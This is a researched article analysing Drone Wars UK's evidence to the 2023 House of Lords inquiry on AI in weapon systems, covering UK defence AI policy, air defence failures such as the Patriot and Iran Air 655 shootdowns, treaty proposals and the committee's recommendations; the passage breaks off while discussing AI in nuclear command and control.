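# Drone Wars UK's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapon systems

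## The 2023 Lords inquiry and the policy it examined

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, spent ten months examining these weapons, the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in them, and the British government's policy. In written evidence to the committee, the campaign group Drone Wars UK criticised the Ministry of Defence's approach to military AI and asked the UK to back a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The committee partly agreed with the group in its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023. The government rejected the central demands of both the group and the committee.

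### The committee

The Lords usually appoints four temporary "special inquiry" committees a session, each with about a year to report on one subject. Peers proposed 20 subjects for 2023. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, in *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), recommended four: community health care, secondary schooling, horticulture and the use of AI in weapon systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-founded Parliament's informal all-party group on AI, proposed the last of these.

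His written proposal, reprinted in Drone Wars UK's *New trials of AI-controlled drones show push towards ‘killer robots’* (2023), argued mainly that Parliament had given military AI too little scrutiny. An earlier Lords committee on AI had left out military uses and said they deserved a committee of their own, but no committee of either House had taken up the subject since. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence had published an AI strategy that Parliament had had little chance to debate. Other states were already pressing for a treaty, and he wrote that the UK's chance to shape the outcome was "fast closing". He wanted the inquiry to ask how far a society should go in handing military operations to algorithms, and whether existing international law was adequate. He also wanted it to test the government's claim that agreed limits would hold back innovation. The Liaison Committee suggested a more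 neutral list of questions that covered the benefits of military AI as well as its risks, and advised all four new committees to limit their work to what they could complete in ten months.

The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. The motion gave it thirteen members, power to send for witnesses and papers, and a deadline of 30 November, according to the copy of the official record in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023). Its chair, Lord Lisvane, is a crossbencher, meaning he sits outside the party groups, and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, according to Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023).

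Several members had professional experience in the field. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the interests they declared at the first public session, on 23 March. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, listed six defence and security businesses that he chaired or advised, including Thales UK. Lord Browne of Ladyton listed several posts in nuclear arms control. Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Coventry also sat on the committee. Drone Wars UK later complained that the whole panel came from the core of the country's political and military establishment.

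The committee issued its call for evidence on 6 March, and Lisvane invited "both experts and non-experts" to reply by 10 April, as reported in Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*. *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023), by Palantir, an American software company that supplies armed forces, reproduces the first three questions. The committee first asked what respondents understood by the term "autonomous weapons system" and whether the UK should adopt an operative definition. It then asked about the risks, benefits and ethical concerns of these weapons and their likely effect on armed forces and combat, and about the safeguards that would make them safe, reliable and accountable. Drone Wars UK's answers to the other three questions cover the adequacy of the existing laws of war, the government's AI strategy,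 and the need for further legislation or regulation.

The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK. It also visited Cambridge and Scotland. The defence procurement minister, James Cartlidge, appeared at the thirteenth session, on 7 September. The government had two months to respond after the report was published.

### Drone Wars UK and its evidence

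Drone Wars UK is a non-governmental organisation that researches armed drones and newer military technologies and campaigns against many of their uses. Its submission is dated April 2023, and Parliament published it as AIW0008. Peter Burt, a researcher at the group, is the only signatory, though citations sometimes credit the evidence to Chris Cole.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, Burt introduced Drone Wars UK as a founding member of both the global and the British Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The global campaign is a coalition seeking a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Clement-Jones put its size in 2022 at more than 180 organisations and academic partners in 66 countries. UNA-UK, the British campaign's coordinator, had lobbied for more parliamentary scrutiny and welcomed the new committee.

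The group came to the inquiry with a settled position and some research to support it. Burt cited three of its studies: one on how human control fails in air defence systems, written with the University of Southern Denmark's Centre for War Studies; a review of military uses of AI; and a December 2022 critique of the policy the Lords were about to examine.

### The terms in dispute

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and the first witnesses before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee disagreed about whether to try. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, gave its definition of one as a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. She told the committee that these weapons are distinctive because the person who activates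 one does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. The weapon responds when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. This definition does not require AI, so it covers land mines, as very crude autonomous weapons, and the air defences on many warships. The US definition, which Palantir recommended to the committee, is also based on what the weapon does after activation and does not specify the technology.

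Noam Lubell, a professor of law at the University of Essex, thought a definition of autonomous weapons might do more harm than good. He said most proposed definitions would cover missiles that armed forces have used since the 1980s. They also focus on autonomy, although he thought AI caused most of the concern, and they treat autonomy as a property of a whole weapon when it usually belongs to one function within it. New technology would also soon make any fixed definition outdated. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London added that a narrow definition would miss cases where an AI system identifies a target and an ordinary fighter jet then attacks it.

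Hinds did not mind a definition that included existing weapons, because she did not want to ban everything it covered. The ICRC would prohibit weapons too unpredictable for people to control and weapons that target people, and would limit the use of the others. Lord Browne made a more practical objection to Lubell, that legislators have to start somewhere.

Whether a government can truthfully say that it has no such weapons also depends on the definition it chooses. Lubell recalled American officials saying that they used them under human supervision, while British officials said that they did not have them and never would, although both were talking about the same systems. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark read the stricter British usage as covering only weapons under the overall control of some highly sophisticated AI that does not yet exist.

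Drone Wars UK chose one of the broadest definitions available. Burt applied the term to a wide range of technologies that use armed force based on sensor inputs processed by a computer. He took that approach from Article 36, a British campaign group that also sent its own evidence to the inquiry.

The organisation shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Officials call this check an Article 36 review. From here on, "Article 36" alone means the campaign group.

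Such a review mainly applies international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on conduct in armed conflict. The Ministry of Defence sums it up in four principles. Distinction requires forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids needless suffering. When Lord Fairfax of Cameron suggested that machines might make fewer bad decisions, Hinds stressed that these duties fall on people. She said IHL requires operators to be able to stop an unlawful attack, which they cannot do if a weapon acts faster than they can follow.

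Campaigners propose "meaningful human control" as the answer to that problem. Burt said this requires a person to oversee the weapon, understand how it functions, and be aware of what its use will do in the situation at hand. Someone who merely presses a button to approve whatever the computer proposes would fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, which has worked on the subject since 2017. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding. The group decides by unanimity, so any one state can block a decision. Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* quotes the German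 Institute for International and Security Affairs, which by July 2022 was calling regulation "an increasingly remote prospect". In October 2022, 70 states including the UK and the United States told the UN General Assembly that internationally agreed rules on these weapons were needed, with both prohibitions and regulations, but they did not settle whether the rules should be a treaty.

### British policy in early 2023

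The committee examined policy set out in two documents from June 2022. The first, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), is a plan for adopting AI throughout the armed forces and the department. The ministry wanted to become "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". It had four objectives: to prepare its people, data and computing for AI; to adopt AI "at pace and scale"; to strengthen the British defence AI industry; and to influence how AI develops worldwide. The ministry already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes.

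The ministry argued for moving quickly because adversaries were investing heavily and AI would shorten the time commanders have to decide. Many of the uses it had in mind were routine. Its example from the field was a May 2021 exercise in which soldiers cut their planning time by using a machine-learning program to process data about terrain and surroundings. But it also meant to use AI in combat. It described autonomy as a five-step scale, from equipment that a person operates throughout to systems that make independent decisions within goals set by humans. It held that the right degree of oversight depends on the system, the mission and the circumstances, with one firm exception, which was that political control of British nuclear weapons would stay with humans at all times.

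The companion document, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), covers ethics, safety and law. The ministry compared AI to electricity. It argued that nobody planning a major new system starts by debating whether electricity will make it unsafe, and that engineers instead deal with the dangers in design, testing and use. It proposed to treat AI the same way and to avoid early limits that might prove arbitrary or soon become outdated.

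Five ethical principles apply to every use of AI in defence, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: officials must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life. "People" includes the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable humans must answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear before anyone deploys it.
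- Understanding: those who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role. The ministry accepted that some machine-learning systems defy full explanation, and asked instead that someone be able to audit the system or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them, including harms that appear only as a system learns or moves to a new setting.
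- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, with regular retesting.

The ministry developed these over 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts. It also convened an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members included Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36. The panel had only an advisory role and took no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

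The ministry did not rule out AI in weapon systems, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be live supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to open fire faster than any person could react. It argued that requiring real-time supervision in that situation would be an unnecessary constraint. Officials were to decide case by case how much human involvement each system needs.

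In an annex, the ministry wrote that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are "not acceptable", and that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them". Both sides in the later argument quote this statement most. The word "fully" matters because the ship's defences are an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, yet the ministry can have them without contradicting itself, since people set their limits in advance. The ministry had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon to mark the boundary more exactly. The 2018 Lords committee had urged the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'; the government declined at first and later adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee.

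The Ministry of Defence held that international humanitarian law (IHL) was enough, and that Article 36 reviews would catch weapons that could not comply. It called IHL "the most appropriate way of regulating new means and methods of warfare", because its rules concern a weapon's effects and so apply to any technology. Internationally, the ministry preferred to build shared norms and codes of conduct, and was willing to work with other states on a list of characteristics that would make it impossible for a weapon to comply with IHL. It wanted to do that work mainly in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

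The five principles were still the ministry's framework in 2025, but by the end of that year its officials were considering a revision. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the head of the ministry's AI and autonomy unit told the ethics panel that the approach needed refreshing after the rapid changes in AI since 2022.

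## What Drone Wars UK told the committee

Peter Burt's main demand in his answers to the committee's six questions was that Britain help negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Most of his factual evidence concerned air defence systems, which armed forces have used for decades and which have repeatedly shot down the wrong aircraft.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Burt proposed a treaty with two tiers. The first would ban weapons that target people, such as anti-personnel sentry robots, and weapons that people cannot effectively control. He said people cannot effectively control a system when nobody can explain how it works, when it can set its own goals, or when it is too fast and complex for a person to follow. The ban would include any weapon whose target profile (the pattern of sensor readings it treats as a target) comes from machine learning or can change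 without human approval.

The clause on machine learning would apply broadly. Software that recognises vehicles in camera images normally learns to do so from examples, so the ban would cover a weapon that used such software to choose its targets, even if it attacked only tanks.

The second tier would cover all other weapons under Burt's broad definition, including automated air defences. These weapons would stay legal, but states, manufacturers and commanders would have a duty to keep them under meaningful human control and within the laws of war.

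Burt thought there was little time left. Armed forces in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and the Middle East had begun to use weapons that still needed a person to approve each attack, but a technical upgrade could remove that step. Many military machines not involved in targeting already ran without human control, and he feared they were making autonomy seem normal.

### The study of air defence systems

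An air defence system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, a computer to sort them, and guns or missiles to destroy the hostile ones. Burt listed five failures: the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 in 2020, and two attacks on friendly aircraft by American Patriot batteries in 2003. He attributed them to the speed of these systems, the complexity of their tasks, and the demands they place on operators. He argued that as computers took over more of the work, operators turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, and their control over particular decisions to fire became "increasingly meaningless".

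He took this argument from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), Drone Wars UK's joint study with the University of Southern Denmark. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, both scholars of international relations, catalogued 28 air defence systems operated by at least 60 states, using public material such as manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets and press reports. Where they could, they recorded how soon each system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room is left for human control. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detection. They then studied the five failures, because disasters leave a fuller public record of what the operators were doing.

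Bode and Watts acknowledged that the true capabilities of these systems are often secret and that outsiders rarely know the rules under which crews may fire. A set of failures can also show how human control breaks down, but not how often. The study was not independent of the group that later cited it, since Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Burt both commented on drafts. In his own submission to the Lords, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts put the finding more cautiously than Burt did, writing that operators "in certain situations" appeared to have found it difficult to exercise deliberate control, and that public sources are generally not enough to verify an operator's part in authorising a strike.

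The study also contradicted Drone Wars UK's own allies. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written that Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, and Iron Dome, an Israeli missile defence system, seemed to stay under meaningful human control. They fire at munitions in fairly controlled settings, and a person can override them. Bode and Watts doubted that an override gives the operator meaningful control when there are only a few seconds to use it.

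### The Patriot attacks

Patriot is the best example for Burt's argument, and official inquiries have described it in some detail. Its software classifies each object on the radar as an aircraft or a type of missile, mainly by how it flies. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they have set the system to "ready", it can fire by itself unless they veto it. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army became so confident in this mode between the two Gulf Wars that it cut its crews' training and used less experienced people.

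On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules for self-defence and launched a missile. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

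Several of the RAF inquiry's findings support Burt. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The army had trained its crews to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

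Other causes had little to do with automation. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

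Speed explains less here than Burt's summary suggests. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only seconds to use their veto, yet this crew had a minute and decided to launch. They mainly lacked a reason to doubt what the screen showed. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training covered generic threats rather than how to spot false alarms.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, came closer to Burt's view. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq, where there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile Patriot engaged. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But it also blamed the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises, and the failure of different air defence systems to share data.

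The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Bode and Watts report that two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the same campaign, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Both counts are accurate, but Burt mentioned only the failures.

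### The three airliners

Automation explains the other cases less well. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the official investigation found that the plane was climbing and inside its air corridor, contrary to the Pentagon's first account. Crew members also remembered a military identification signal that, according to Snopes, none of the ship's consoles had shown.

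The ship's combat system, Aegis, had displayed the climb correctly, and Bode and Watts quote the investigators' finding that it "performed as designed". A nearby frigate without Aegis received the same radar data, and its captain held fire. But Bode and Watts trace part of the confusion to Aegis, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy plane without the Aegis ship's captain knowing. The case supports Burt on complexity and the strain on operators, but it does not show the danger of letting a computer choose targets, because the crew disregarded correct information from the computer.

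The MH17 case adds very little. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon, but Bode and Watts concede that it is uncertain how much control humans had over it. The launcher seems to have been operating without its usual command and radar vehicles, so its crew probably could not tell civilian aircraft from military ones.

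Flight PS752 is a better example of time pressure. Iranian forces were expecting American retaliation on 8 January 2020 when one of their Tor-M1 batteries shot the airliner down near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had been warned of cruise missiles and mistook the plane for one. The operator could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. But Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner's flight would not have matched the software's profile for a cruise missile.

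Bode and Watts argue that officials who blame "human error" divert attention from weapons that make their operators likely to fail. This is a fair point about the Patriot attacks, where the crew trusted their machine too much, but it is harder to apply to all five incidents because the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little.

### Whether an autonomous weapon could ever be acceptable

Burt's moral objection would apply even if autonomous weapons never caused accidents. He argued that a machine has no compassion and cannot answer for what it does, so letting it decide to kill treats the victim as a mere object. He concluded that no autonomous weapon could be "safe, reliable, and accountable", and that letting a machine take a human life could never be ethically acceptable.

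Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, set out the main reply in his own evidence. People who judge weapons by their outcomes point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear and anger, which a machine does not feel. Enemark was not persuaded because, although a sensor may recognise the shape of a rifle, a moral decision depends on who is carrying it and why. He added that even if AI made each attack less harmful, it might speed up fighting so much that conflicts escalated more often.

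Burt gave the outcome argument much less attention. He wrote, without offering evidence, that the benefits would be negligible for the vast majority of citizens. Air defence is an obvious counterexample, since it protects the people a missile would otherwise hit. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites ship self-defence as a case where keeping a person in the loop can make a weapon work less well.

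Burt also said that no autonomous weapon can be acceptable but proposed a treaty that permits some of them, which seems inconsistent. His broad definition explains most of the apparent inconsistency. In his first answer, the term is broad enough to include a gun that shoots down missiles. In his third, it seems to mean a machine that decides by itself to kill someone. If so, his moral claim applies roughly to the weapons he would ban, and he can consistently propose regulating the rest. But he never said that he had changed the meaning. The Ministry of Defence had already disowned "fully" autonomous weapons, so it could accept the narrow claim without accepting the broad one.

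The definition also leaves unclear where air defence belongs. Burt would ban weapons too fast for people to control, yet he put air defences in the permitted tier, even though his own evidence suggests that some are too fast to control. Whether they belong there depends on what counts as control. The ministry thought that limits set in advance could be enough, while Bode and Watts held that the operator's ability to understand and question the decision to fire matters most.

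Burt's proposal also leaves it unclear whether a treaty should ban or regulate the Harpy, an Israeli munition that Enemark uses as an example. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into the radar. Its makers limit where and for how long it can fly, and it targets only equipment, but it apparently cannot abort an attack if people come near.

### Existing law and the call for a treaty

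Burt disagreed with the ministry's view that IHL was enough. He thought autonomous weapons would create situations its drafters could not have foreseen, and he expected states to bend the law to suit themselves. He quoted Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, who told the newspaper Haaretz in 2009 that "International law progresses through violations". Reisner meant that a forbidden act becomes permissible once enough countries do it.

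Burt's main example was targeted killing by drone. He accused the American, Israeli and Russian militaries, and at times the British, of carrying out operations that broke with the conventional reading of the law and constructing justifications for them afterwards. He expected that a state that wanted autonomous weapons would do the same.

Bode and Watts note that since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as Patriot use lethal force, but has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thought that in practice "a warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it. The example supports Burt's worry that practice erodes rules, but it also suggests that a treaty requiring "meaningful" control could be eroded in the same way unless it defined the term precisely. Burt hoped that a treaty would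 settle grey areas and deter violations by making it a war crime to use weapons outside human control.

He counted 87 states in favour of a binding treaty, 11 against and 36 with no declared position. He wrote that, besides Russia, the opponents were mainly states that were aligned with the United States or exported arms. His figures came from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He called the 87 "a majority of nations", but they are a majority only of the 134 states in the tally, not of the UN's 193 members.

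Burt deliberately included China among the supporters because the ministry's strategy treated it as an adversary. But China's position was much narrower than his. In Geneva in April 2018, its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper described these weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a treaty on those terms could leave out most of what Burt wanted to ban.

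### The attack on the ministry's strategy

Burt accepted that the Defence AI Strategy explained to some extent how the ministry would develop military AI, but said it did not explain why the ministry needed to. In the foreword, the Defence Secretary warned against ceding a "vital advantage" to adversaries. Burt summarised this as "if we don't do this, then others will", and objected that the same reasoning could justify any new weapon. He saw no sign that ministers had seriously considered alternatives, such as easing international tensions or working with other states to stop harmful technologies from spreading.

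This is a good reason not to treat the argument as sufficient, although rivals' weapons may still be a reason to build one's own. Burt was less convincing when he disputed the strategy's claim that adversaries would use AI unethically. "In fact, we know no such thing", he wrote, arguing that too little was public about Russian and Chinese doctrine. But in his previous answer he had accused the Russian military of deliberately stretching the laws of war.

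He also argued that AI was too error-prone for driverless cars, let alone for weapons. That comparison is now dated, because driverless taxis operate commercially in several American cities. But how AI performs on city streets is weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

Burt criticised the ministry's ethics policy most harshly. The ministry had said that it wanted to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and Burt found that its ethical commitments came with warnings that they must not get in the way. He concluded that the ministry would use the policy as a "fig-leaf" to win over industry and universities without committing itself to real controls.

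The wording shows that the ministry gave priority to adoption, but not that officials would ignore their own principles. Burt did not name a British weapons programme in which they had, although the group addressed individual programmes in later work. Watts told the committee about Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition that the ministry cancelled at a reported loss of £95 million, and about the ministry's order for the American Switchblade 300. The manufacturer says that a person must approve each Switchblade strike, but its officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

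Burt also objected to the safety standard in the ministry's strategy, which said AI risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British safety engineers widely use this standard, which weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it further. Burt thought it too weak for a technology with such novel features. He wanted a stricter, precautionary standard, above all for AI in combat and in the early stages of development, and thought the ministry could relax it once there was more confidence in a system.

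The Patriot case lends some support to this objection. ALARP works best when engineers can estimate a risk, and Bode and Watts point out that nobody can test how such a complex system will behave in every situation it may meet. But Burt did not say how much evidence of safety would be enough, or discuss the risk of holding back a defensive system that might save lives. He also complained that the ministry had not explained how harm from military AI could be "eliminated", a standard no weapon could meet.

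### Five measures for Britain

In his last answer Burt proposed five steps that the UK could take itself:

1. Pass an AI Act that bans the most harmful uses and has no military exemption. He cited the European Union's legislation as a model, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so he was asking Britain to go further.
2. Create an independent AI regulator with "real teeth" and authority over the armed forces. He said that the ministry's internal regulators had lower standards than civilian ones and were less transparent, though he cited no evidence for this.
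3. State clearly that British weapons will always be under meaningful human control, and support a treaty that makes this a requirement of IHL.
4. Tighten export controls on military and dual-use technology, and ban arms sales to governments with poor human rights records.
5. Introduce a "digital Hippocratic oath", through which universities and professional institutes would commit computer scientists to ethical principles. Burt thought that engineering and computing had done far less than the biosciences to teach researchers about the possible misuse of their work.

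Only the third deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and a government could adopt it without waiting for an international treaty. Burt expected the government, the technology industry and researchers who favoured wide use of AI to dislike all five. He told the committee that parliamentarians and civil society would "have to fight hard" for them.

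## Where the committee agreed with Drone Wars UK and where it did not

The committee and Drone Wars UK agreed that people must keep control of weapons and that the Ministry of Defence was too secretive. But Burt wanted rules to keep certain weapons out of every country's arsenal, while the committee wanted British forces to adopt AI in weapons under conditions that Parliament and the public could accept.

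### What the committee recommended

The Ministry of Defence reprinted all 36 of the report's conclusions and recommendations in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The committee thought that autonomous weapons with AI could be faster, more efficient and more accurate than existing weapons, and might reduce casualties. It told the government to put enough research and money into realising this potential. It also told the government to compare the new weapons with human-operated ones, allowing for human error, a comparison Burt never proposed.

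The committee's main condition was human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and above all when the weapon selects and attacks targets. It said operators should know enough about a system to override it with confidence. It also said the ministry should write standards for testing these weapons, although it accepted that it might be impossible to test one against every situation it could meet.

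The committee doubted that the Ministry of Defence could buy military AI competently. It recommended that independent executives overhaul the purchasing process, with regular outside audits after a system enters service. It also found that the ministry paid AI specialists about half of what companies offered, and suggested new pay scales or secondments from industry. It listed both pay and ethical concerns as barriers to recruitment. Burt's "digital Hippocratic oath" would probably have made recruitment harder.

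Finally, the committee wanted the government to "seek, establish and retain public confidence and democratic endorsement", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It called for more public understanding of autonomous weapons and a larger role for Parliament in decisions about them. None of the 36 points covers the possibility that the public might refuse. Drone Wars UK had some reason to call much of the report a "road-map" for putting AI into weapons and building public support for it. It later called the report "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony*.

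### The two positions compared

| Subject | Burt's evidence | The committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Article 36's broad description for Britain; an international definition to come from treaty talks | British definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, without delay |
| Human control | Meaningful human control of every weapon | Meaningful human control of every autonomous weapon with AI that Britain deploys |
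| IHL | Inadequate | The government must show that its weapons comply; states should agree on what compliance requires |
| Treaty | A binding treaty | An "effective international instrument", binding or not |
| Weapons that target people | A ban | No recommendation |
| Regulator | An independent agency with authority over the armed forces | No new regulator; independent advice on purchasing and independent audits |
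| Export controls | Tighter controls; no arms sales to governments with poor human rights records | Limits on the spread of the technology behind autonomous weapons, mainly to keep it from non-state groups |
| Transparency | A complaint that the ministry's internal regulators are not open enough | Annual figures for AI spending, publication of the ethics panel's papers, and more information for Parliament |

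Drone Wars UK and the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee seem closest on human control, but the committee did not settle what it means. It acknowledged that "context-appropriate" control is hard to define and listed what it depends on, such as the operator's training and how long the weapon runs, but only "noted" the ministry's definition. Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had warned the committee that "context-appropriate" leaves open which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate, and how anyone could verify it.

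The ministry could therefore accept the committee's demand without changing its policy. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, promised "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control" (Hansard, 2024). For Burt, context-appropriate involvement does not guarantee meaningful control, because he required the operator to understand the weapon and foresee its effects.

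The committee and Drone Wars UK disagreed more sharply about weapons that keep learning after deployment. Burt would ban any weapon whose target profile can change without human approval. Richard Moyes of the group Article 36 told the committee that an operator could not effectively control a weapon that went on learning its target profiles in use. The committee instead treated some of these weapons as potentially lawful, asking the government to show that its Article 36 weapons reviews could handle them and to decide how much change should trigger a new review.

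The committee did not recommend a ban on weapons that target people, which was its largest omission from the campaigners' point of view. Moyes said that carrying a gun does not automatically make a person a lawful target, a legal version of Enemark's point about the rifle. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member, asked whether Moyes would still ban automatic sentry guns on the Korean border if North Korea built identical ones. Moyes said he would.

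One likely reason for the omission is that the committee based its proposed prohibition on compliance with IHL. Moyes himself had said that a rule against targeting people would be more a precaution than an interpretation of existing law. When Drone Wars UK welcomed the report, it listed this ban among the campaign's key demands but did not say that the committee had not recommended one.

The committee asked for more transparency than Burt did. Drone Wars UK already had good evidence that transparency was lacking. In 2023 it used freedom of information law to request a list of the "over 200" AI programmes mentioned in the Defence AI Strategy. The ministry supplied 73, withheld some names on security grounds, and admitted that it had never held a list of 200 but had extrapolated from a 2019 survey that found about 140. Minto told the Lords that AI-specific research had cost more than £54 million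 in the previous financial year. He put spending on AI within other military activities at nearer £400 million, but said it was hard to separate from the cost of the surrounding systems.

### An instrument or a treaty

On 4 December 2023, three days after the report came out, Drone Wars UK wrote that the committee had taken "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". The recommendation it quoted as proof calls for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument". The committee was unequivocal that agreement was urgent, but it did not favour a treaty over other forms. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), it explained that the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify IHL, and that "each approach has its advocates".

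The committee wanted to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but this would add little to existing law, which already forbids using a weapon in breach of IHL. In March 2023, the British government had co-sponsored draft articles aimed at autonomous weapons that are by nature "incapable of use" within IHL. The committee's prohibition was therefore closer to the government's position than to Burt's, which would also prohibit weapons that target people or that learned their target profiles from data.

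Neutral wording may also have suited the committee because its members disagreed. In the 2024 debate, Lord Clement-Jones said the UK should lead in establishing new international law on autonomous weapons. Hamilton, who had signed the same report, said he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front".

The committee sided more clearly with campaigners on the Geneva talks. It found it "surprising" that the government wanted to confine them to the CCW's expert group, where a year of discussion had produced no substantive results. It added that leaving "international law and norm setting to others" was not in British interests. That phrase came almost word for word from the evidence given on 8 June by Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who had recently co-chaired Human Rights Watch's London committee.

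Walker's testimony shaped at least that sentence. The 36 conclusions and recommendations can't be traced to Burt's submission in the same way, because none of them mentions Drone Wars UK and other witnesses made many of the same points. The group said only that the Lords had echoed its concerns. It did suggest that pressure from the committee "may well have been an influence" on Britain's vote for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. But that vote came before the report, so any pressure must have come from the hearings, and the group offered no evidence of it.

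### Nuclear weapons and other people's weapons

Burt did not mention nuclear weapons, but the committee made them one of its four main subjects. It asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. The committee feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide during a crisis, that an enemy could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

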